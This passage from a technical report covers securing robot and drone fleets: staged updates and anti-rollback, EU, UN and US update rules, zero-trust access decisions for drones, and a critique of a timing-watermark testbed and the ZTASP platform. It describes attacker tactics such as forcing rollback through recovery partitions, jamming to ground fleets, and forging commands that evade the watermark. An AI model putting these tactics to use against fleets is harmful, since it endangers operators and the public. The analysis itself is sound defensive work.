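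An attacker could exploit this fallback by cutting the power or jamming the network during the check, which would leave the robot on the vulnerable release 47. The update server should therefore report robots that repeatedly fail the check, especially if other robots with the same hardware succeed.

#### Attesting and widening

After a successful health check, the robot sends the verifier a signed quote containing the hashes of release 48. Unlike a "download complete" message, the quote gives the company evidence that the robot started the new release. If all five robots pass and work normally for a day, the director offers the release to the next 45.

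If a fault appears, the director stops offering release 48 and commands the updated robots to return to partition A. They can do so only if anti-rollback still permits release 47.

### Anti-rollback against recovery

An anti-rollback check compares the software's security version v with a minimum c that an attacker can't reset. The robot starts the software only if v ≥ c. Suppose release 47 has security version 6, and release 48 fixes a Bluetooth flaw and has security version 7. Once the robot raises c to 7, it won't start release 47, so an attacker can't bring back the flaw by reinstalling the old release. The operator can't return to release 47 either, even if release 48 turns out to drain the battery.

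The robot should therefore raise the minimum only after release 48 has run successfully. Android's verified boot likewise waits until the new system has started successfully before raising its stored minimum. A company can wait longer, perhaps a week, to find faults that a short health check misses. During that week the company can return to release 47 if release 48 proves faulty, but an attacker with enough access can also reinstall release 47.

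The security version should not increase with every release. Some chips store the minimum accepted version in one-way fuses and use one fuse for each increase. Monthly increases would use up 32 fuses in two years and eight months. If the company raises the version only for serious flaws, say four times a year, the fuses last eight years.

If a fault appears after the company has raised the minimum security version, it can still *roll forward*. It adds the Bluetooth repair to the code of release 47 and publishes the result as release 49 with security version 7. This restores the robot's earlier behaviour without the Bluetooth flaw. The new release takes time to build and test, and someone has to install it by cable on any robot that can no longer connect.

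Many devices also keep a factory copy of their software in a recovery partition for emergencies. If the anti-rollback check covers that copy, the robot won't start it once the minimum version is first raised. If the check doesn't cover it, an attacker can use recovery mode to restore the original flaws. The company therefore has to update the recovery copy before raising the minimum.

#### Changing the reference values in step

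The verifier's list of reference values changes in stages along with the robots:

| Stage | Releases the verifier accepts | Robot's minimum security version |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 47 | 6 |
| First group restarts | 47 or 48 from the five chosen robots, 47 from the others | 6 |
| All robots have had the offer | 47 or 48 | 6 |
| A week after success | 48 | 7 |

Tracking which release each robot should be running helps the verifier detect mistakes and attacks. If a robot outside the first group reports release 48, either the director has made an error or somebody has installed the release another way. A verifier with a single list of allowed releases for the whole fleet would accept the report.

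If the company removed release 47 from the list too soon, robots that fell back to partition A would fail attestation just when the company needed to reach and repair them. Leaving it on the list indefinitely would let an attacker keep a robot on the flawed release. Robots in storage need a separate rule, such as being allowed to reach only the update server until they have installed the current release.

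An update can also lock a robot out of its disk if the disk key is tied to the boot measurements. For example, if a TPM releases the key only when its PCRs have the values for release 47, the robot can't unlock its disk after starting release 48. The robot has to authorize the new values before it restarts, while it can still obtain the key. It also has to keep the old authorization as long as the company wants to be able to return to partition A.

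### Legal duties on updates

#### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for most products that contain software and can connect to other devices or a network. Its main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must distribute updates securely and provide security updates without delay, free of charge in most cases. Where technically feasible, they must keep security updates separate from updates that add functions. They must support each product for at least five years, unless it is expected to be in use for less time.

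The Act also calls for automatic security updates by default where appropriate, with a way to postpone them or opt out. According to its preamble, automatic updates may be unsuitable in industrial settings where they could interrupt operations. A warehouse company could therefore control when its robots restart.

Manufacturers must keep each security update available for at least ten years, or for the rest of the support period if that is longer. Old signed versions will therefore be easy to find, which makes an anti-rollback check more important.

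Reporting duties began earlier, on 11 September 2026, and also cover products already on the market. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, or of a severe incident affecting the product's security. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours. The Act's preamble gives malware in a manufacturer's update channel as an example of a severe incident.

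The attack on Quantum Systems came about six weeks after these duties began. The Act exempts products made exclusively for defence or national security, but Antipov reports that a version of QBase also serves the company's Trinity Pro surveying drones. That version might therefore not be exempt. The Act also exempts products certified under EU aviation rules, although many small drones don't need such certification.

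#### UN Regulation 156

UN Regulation 156 governs software updates for road vehicles, including cars, buses and lorries. The EU has applied it to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. It covers self-driving lorries that need type approval, but not drones or small pavement delivery robots.

The manufacturer needs a certified process for managing updates, and the certificate lasts up to three years. The manufacturer must record which software versions belong to each approved vehicle type and check whether an update affects the approval. The vehicle must have enough power to complete the installation. If an update fails, the vehicle must return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

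Because the regulation allows either outcome, a manufacturer can use anti-rollback to block a dangerous old version, provided the vehicle then remains safely parked. It also requires protection of the update's authenticity and integrity, but does not prescribe TUF, Uptane or any other design.

#### Foreign-made drones in the United States

On 22 December 2025, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-made drones and their critical components to its Covered List of equipment that it considers a national security risk. New models on the list can't get the radio approval they need for sale in the United States, although the FCC later exempted some products. Owners may keep using models that the FCC had already approved.

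The FCC also restricts changes to approved equipment on the list, and new firmware can count as a change. It temporarily waived this restriction for software and firmware updates that protect US users, initially until at least 1 January 2027. Without such a waiver, the restriction could leave drones flying with unpatched flaws that attackers know about, as a freeze attack does.

A foreign manufacturer, or a government that can give it orders, might use an update to take control of its drones. Signature checks don't prevent this, because the manufacturer holds the signing key. Blocking the manufacturer's updates prevents the attack but also blocks software fixes.

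A fleet operator can reduce the conflict by requiring its own signature in addition to the manufacturer's, or by running the Uptane director itself. The manufacturer could then publish a release but could not install it on the operator's drones without the operator's approval. The operator would have time to test the release on a few aircraft and examine its network traffic, though it might still miss a well-hidden function.

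## Zero-trust access decisions in a fleet

Even if an operator tests and approves every update, there may be robots that shouldn't receive a particular map or give orders to other machines. A drone with approved software may belong to a contractor, or its pilot may have gone off duty. Under zero trust, the operator's systems check facts such as ownership and pilot status at each request.

### NIST's model

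*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), the standard description from NIST, assumes that an attacker is already inside the network. It compares a conventional network to an airport terminal, where anyone who has passed the security check can walk among the gates. It calls such an area an *implicit trust zone* and recommends keeping it as small as possible, with the checkpoint close to whatever it protects.

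The model has seven tenets:

| Tenet | Example in a robot fleet |
|---|---|
| Treat every data source and service as a resource | Maps, camera feeds and motors all need access rules |
| Secure all communication, wherever it travels | Messages inside the robot need protection too |
| Grant access for one session, with the fewest rights that will do | A drone that may read a map may not change it |
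| Decide by a policy that takes current conditions into account | The same drone gets a different answer once its software is out of date |
| Monitor the state of every device | The operator collects attestation results |
| Authenticate and authorize before access, and keep re-checking | A login at breakfast doesn't last all day |
| Collect information and use it to improve security | The operator studies refused requests |

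In the third tenet, Rose and colleagues allow the check to have happened "sometime recently" instead of directly before each transaction. This is less strict than the slogan "never trust, always verify" suggests, and it matters for machines that lose contact.

Three components make and apply each decision:

| Component | Task | Place in a drone fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Policy engine | Decides whether to allow a request | The operator's server, perhaps with a copy at the ground station |
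| Policy administrator | Carries out the decision by issuing a credential and opening or closing the connection | The fleet management software |
| Policy enforcement point | Blocks or admits traffic | A gateway in front of the map server, and programs on each drone |

A fleet needs many enforcement points. The motor program that rejects a camera's speed commands under DDS-Security is one, and a flight controller that rejects commands from a compromised onboard computer would be another. Small motor controllers can't check credentials themselves, so the onboard computer has to act as their gateway. NIST describes a similar arrangement for old databases and warns that a shared gateway may not protect each resource behind it individually. Here, an attacker who takes over the onboard computer could reach every motor behind it.

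### A drone asks for the live map

Suppose a company flies drones over a flooded town. At 14:00, drone 4 is parked at the base and asks to join the mission and receive a live map showing rescuers and other aircraft. The policy engine gathers five inputs:

| Input | Value at 14:00 | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | Valid, and on the fleet list | Both |
| Attestation result | Passed at 13:54 | Passed within the last 15 minutes |
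| Software version | Release 12 | Release 12 or later |
| Operator's role | Pilot assigned to this mission | The same |
| Location | 2 km from the flood | Within 5 km |

The request then goes through these steps:

1. The drone sends its request to the gateway in front of the map server and proves its identity with its certificate.
2. The gateway passes the request to the policy administrator, which forwards it to the policy engine.
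3. The policy engine finds that all five inputs meet their requirements, allows the request and logs the decision.
4. The administrator signs a credential that lets drone 4 read this mission's map and publish its own position. The credential names the drone's public key, so a thief who copies it can't use it without the private key.
5. The gateway checks the credential and admits the drone.

The company normally issues credentials for ten minutes, but this one should not outlast the evidence behind it. It therefore expires at the earlier of two times:

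min(14:00 + 10 min, 13:54 + 15 min) = 14:09

If the drone requests access at 14:20 with the same attestation result, the policy engine denies the request because the result is 26 minutes old, even though the other four inputs are still good. The administrator can tell the drone to attest again. An unaltered drone can do so in about a second and then gets its credential, but an altered one remains without access.

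Even a new quote describes only the software the drone loaded at its last start (see the section on remote attestation), so the rule should also limit the time since that start.

#### Fixed requirements or a score

NIST also allows a policy engine to base its decision on a total score. Suppose the certificate is worth 30 points, attestation 30, the software version 15, the operator's role 15 and the location 10, and a drone needs 70 points to get the map. A drone with no valid attestation result can still score 70 from the other four, so an attacker with stolen credentials could make up for altered software partly by flying the drone to an approved location.

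A trust score suits uncertain inputs, such as unusual behaviour, but the certificate and attestation should be compulsory. Location deserves little weight because a drone usually reports its own position and may have received a forged GPS signal. *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* gives the same low weight to Remote ID, the identity and position that EU and US rules require drones to broadcast, because most implementations don't authenticate the broadcasts.

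### When a drone fails a check in the air

Unlike a laptop, a drone may be 100 metres above a street when it loses access to a server, so its access policy has to cover what it does next as well as which data it may receive.

*Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* points out that NIST's model assumes steady contact between the policy engine and the device. A drone that leaves 5G coverage may fall back to LoRaWAN, a long-range network for sensors that carries 0.3 to 50 kilobits per second and doesn't support attestation. At the lowest rate, sending 10 KB of evidence would take about four and a half minutes. Sending a 500-byte result that the verifier had already signed would take 13 seconds, so the drone should collect a signed result before it leaves good coverage.

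An attacker may also cause the switch. Someone who jams 5G can push the drone onto a network with weaker protection, so the drone's permissions should depend on its own credential and never on which radio it is using.

The operator has four main responses to a drone that goes silent or fails a check:

| Response | When it fits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | A short loss of contact on a planned route | An infected drone keeps all its access |
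| Reduce privileges | Missing or expired evidence | The mission loses the drone's data |
| Return home | A long loss of contact, or altered software on the onboard computer only | The drone needs a trustworthy position and enough battery |
| Land | Failing navigation or a nearly empty battery | The drone may come down on people, in water or beside an attacker |

An access policy should treat missing attestation evidence differently from bad evidence. A silent drone may only be behind a hill, so reducing its privileges is a reasonable first step. The map server can stop sending it rescuers' positions while it keeps flying its stored route. A quote with an unknown hash is a stronger reason to end the drone's mission, although the hash may be unknown because of a mistake in the verifier's list.

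An infected drone may ignore an order to return, so the operator can rely only on enforcement points outside the infected part, such as the map server and the other drones. If the onboard computer fails its check but the flight controller passes, the flight controller can stop accepting target positions from the computer and fly the drone home by itself. This works only if the developer has programmed that response and the flight controller can receive the result of the check without going through the onboard computer.

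Completely excluding a drone from the network could cause a collision. The other drones should still receive its position reports, treat them as unverified and keep a greater distance from it.

A wheeled robot has an easier choice because stopping is usually safe, although it might block a fire exit. A humanoid may fall over if its motors lose power.

### Cached decisions and slow revocation

A drone or gateway that can't reach the policy engine has to rely on an earlier decision. It can check a credential's signature and expiry time offline, but not whether the operator has since withdrawn the credential. Expiry is then the only form of revocation that works, and it depends on a trustworthy clock.

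Suppose each drone renews its credential halfway through its lifetime. When contact fails, at least half the lifetime remains:

| Credential lifetime | Outage a drone always survives | Longest delay in revocation without contact | Renewals per hour, 20 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 1 minute | 2 minutes | 1,200 |
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 240 |
| 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 40 |

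If credentials last ten minutes, a hill that blocks the radio for four minutes doesn't interrupt the mission. But if someone takes over a drone just after it renews its credential, the disconnected drones around it may accept its messages for ten minutes. At 10 metres per second, the compromised drone could fly 6 km in that time.

Permissions can have different lifetimes. Permission to command other drones could last two minutes, since its misuse does the most harm, and permission to read the map could last ten minutes. Permission to fly home along a reserved route should last for the whole flight.

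Drones can also pass each other a signed, numbered list of revoked credentials, but the list won't reach a group that has lost all contact.

### Grounding a fleet with false alarms

A strict policy gives an attacker another way to stop a fleet. If credentials last two minutes and drones land when their credentials expire, someone who jams the link for two minutes can bring down every drone in range and collect them without breaking into any system. If expiry only removes access to the map, the same jamming makes the drones lose that information temporarily.

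Rose and colleagues list network disruption and tampering with the decision process among the threats to a zero-trust system. An intruder who deleted one reference value from the verifier's list could make every healthy drone fail attestation.

If 20 drones fail attestation in the same minute, the verifier may well be at fault. The operator still can't ignore the alarm, because a malicious update could infect all 20 at once. One reasonable rule is to reduce the drones' privileges automatically but require a person's approval before more than two or three of them return or land. That person needs to see why each drone failed, including whether the evidence was bad or missing.

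### The Texas A&M testbed

*Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets via Hardware Attestation* (Gonzales, Liesdyanto and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of several of these ideas at Texas A&M University. Although the title refers to fleets, the tests used a single TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot carrying a Raspberry Pi and a TPM. A controller sent it speed commands over Wi-Fi 50 times a second, using ROS 2 without DDS-Security.

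Before a mission, the robot had to use the TPM to prove its identity and the state of its software, which added 314 milliseconds to start-up. During the mission, a monitoring server collected records of network traffic and the robot's processor and memory use, and a *timing watermark* helped the robot detect tampering with its commands.

The controller makes this watermark by varying the gaps between packets:

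Δ′ = Δ + w

Here Δ is the normal gap and w is random noise from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds. The robot looks at the last 250 gaps, which cover five seconds, and calculates their *kurtosis*, a measure of how common extreme values are:

K = average of (Δ′ − mean)⁴ ÷ [average of (Δ′ − mean)²]²

A normal distribution has a kurtosis (K) of 3. An attacker who intercepts, changes and forwards packets also delays them unevenly, which alters the distribution of delays. The robot raises an alarm if K falls below 2 or rises above 4.5.

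The watermark detected all 20 injection attacks and raised one false alarm in 20 tests without an attack. Ordinary measurements of delay variation and packet loss did not reveal the attack. A simpler monitor, which checked for changes in the network's table of device addresses, detected the interception in all 10 of its tests.

#### Problems with the watermark

At 50 commands a second, the normal gap is 20 milliseconds, the same as the standard deviation of the noise. About 16 per cent of the calculated gaps would therefore be negative, and a controller can't send a packet before the previous one. The published formula doesn't specify how to handle negative gaps. If the controller redrew the noise for those gaps until they were no longer negative, the average gap would grow to about 26 milliseconds and the robot would receive 39 commands a second instead of 50. If it set them to zero, K would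 average about 2.76, outside the range of 2.8 to 3.2 that Gonzales and colleagues report for normal operation.

That range is itself surprisingly narrow. With 250 samples, even perfect normal noise would give a value outside it about half the time.

The alarm is also easy to trigger. One gap of about 120 milliseconds among 250 normal ones raises K to roughly 4.5. Brief interference or an attacker who wanted a false alarm could cause such a gap.

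There were too few tests to establish reliable rates. Twenty detections out of 20 are compatible with an underlying detection rate as low as 83 per cent, and one false alarm in 20 is compatible with an underlying false-alarm rate from about 0.1 to 25 per cent. If 5 per cent of separate five-second windows gave a false alarm, each robot would produce 36 an hour. At that rate, if one window in 1,000 contained a real attack, only about 2 per cent of alarms would be genuine.

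Five seconds is tolerable for a TurtleBot3, which moves about a metre in that time, but a drone flying at 10 metres per second covers 50 metres. Gonzales and colleagues leave drones to future work.

A more basic weakness is that the robot checks only the shape of the distribution, without a secret key, so an attacker who blocked the real commands could send false ones with suitable random gaps. The experiment didn't test this attack. DDS-Security would have rejected the forged commands, but the researchers left it out because of its processing and message overhead, which they did not measure.

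The TPM check controls which robots may join, but it ends before the mission begins. After that, the monitoring server raises alerts without withdrawing a robot's access. The system therefore makes a zero-trust decision when a robot joins and relies on conventional intrusion detection afterward.

A robot needs a plan for losing contact, as another attack shows. It flooded the Wi-Fi network with forged disconnection messages, which cut off every device. The robot stopped receiving commands and veered off course.

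### ZTASP

*The Zero Trust Autonomous Systems Platform (ZTASP)*, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, describes the most ambitious published design, a platform that connects drones, boats, buoys, ground sensors and their operators. Onboard computers run the institute's operating system, Ghaf, which provides secure boot and isolates programs from each other. Flight controllers run NuttX, and small sensors run a similar system, Zephyr.

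Devices attest to each other before they exchange data. Another program, Secure Runtime Assurance, runs on each device and across the fleet. It checks behaviour against safety rules and can trigger a failsafe. It treats suggestions from AI software as untrusted until other sensors support them. Data can travel over several radio networks at once, and a second ground station elsewhere can take over if the first fails.

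Unlike the Texas A&M experiment, this design keeps checking behaviour after start-up and has planned responses to lost contact. There is much less evidence for it, however. The institute's description gives no figures for how long mutual attestation takes, how often the safety program intervenes wrongly or how soon a compromised drone loses access. According to the description, the protections extend to flight controllers, but NuttX doesn't isolate tasks from each other by default, so that protection depends largely on changes that the description doesn't explain.

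IEEE Spectrum's *GoZTASP* (2026), a notice advertising a free white paper, puts ZTASP at technology readiness level 7, which on the usual nine-point scale means that a prototype has worked in its intended environment. It puts the institute's Saluki flight controllers at level 8, a complete and qualified product, and says that customers already use them. The notice is promotional and gives no test data to support these claims.

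The Technology Innovation Institute's *A Testing Framework for E2E Zero Trust* explains how the institute tests its fleets. Engineers first test each component, then the connected software in a simulator, then the real hardware with simulated surroundings, and finally complete vehicles outdoors. The tests are meant to include jamming, intrusions, the loss of individual drones, and failsafes such as returning home or landing. The order is sensible, and results from the last stage would show whether ZTASP works as described.

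### US defence guidance

The US armed forces have a deadline for zero trust in office systems but no published equivalent for weapons. A law for the 2022 financial year required the Department of Defense (DoD) to develop a zero-trust strategy for both, and for *operational technology*, the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. In April 2025, the DoD Inspector General (2025) found that the department had not finished its zero-trust policies for operational technology or weapon systems.

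The first of those gaps closed in November 2025, when the Department of War (formerly the Defense Department) published *Zero Trust for Operational Technology*. MeriTalk counts 105 activities in it, 84 at the minimum "target" level and 21 at an advanced level. The guidance warns that applying ordinary office security methods to physical equipment can be "ineffective and potentially dangerous", because availability and safety often come before secrecy. It therefore asks for thorough risk reduction before installation, often with tests on a simulator or testbed. Owners may omit activities that can't apply to their equipment, such as receiving threat reports on a machine with no outside connection, but must justify each omission.

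This approach suits robots, but the guidance does not cover weapon systems themselves. It covers the electricity supply to a weapon, for example, but not its targeting or firing systems. A robot that moves goods in a military depot would probably be covered, while an armed drone would not. The Department of War says it will develop separate guidance for weapons.

The guidance also leaves physical security to other specialists and warns that its measures may fail against an intruder with physical access. That division of work is reasonable for a guarded water plant, but a drone that lands in enemy territory has no fence or guard to protect it.

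Slides by Resnick (2025), an adviser to the Pentagon's zero-trust office, give these dates:

| Systems | Target level | Advanced level |
|---|---|---|
| Office IT | Financial year 2027 | Financial year 2032 |
| Operational technology | 2030, provisional | 2033, provisional |
| Weapon systems | None given | None given |

DefenseScoop (2025) reported that Resnick expected a new strategy around March 2026 that would extend beyond office IT. The zero-trust documents in the Department of War's online library include the guidance for operational technology but none for weapon systems. In January 2026, the NSA published guidelines that divide 152 activities from the original strategy into five phases. In April, CISA, the Department of War and other agencies issued a joint guide to zero trust for operational technology.

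Field units may find zero-trust systems hard to run even when the technology is ready. Harper (2026), in *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era*, quotes Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, head of the agency that runs the Pentagon's networks. Stanton said that expecting a combat command to operate a complex zero-trust network without training "is a dream." A drone unit would face the same problem if a wrong setting cut off its aircraft during a mission.

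Older equipment adds to the difficulty. *Pentagon turns cybersecurity focus to weapons systems, operational technology* (Bernstein, 2026) reported on 3 December that defence leaders were working to secure legacy hardware. If an old drone can't check credentials, its operator can put a gateway in front of the ground station, but an attacker could bypass the gateway by sending commands directly to the drone's radio.
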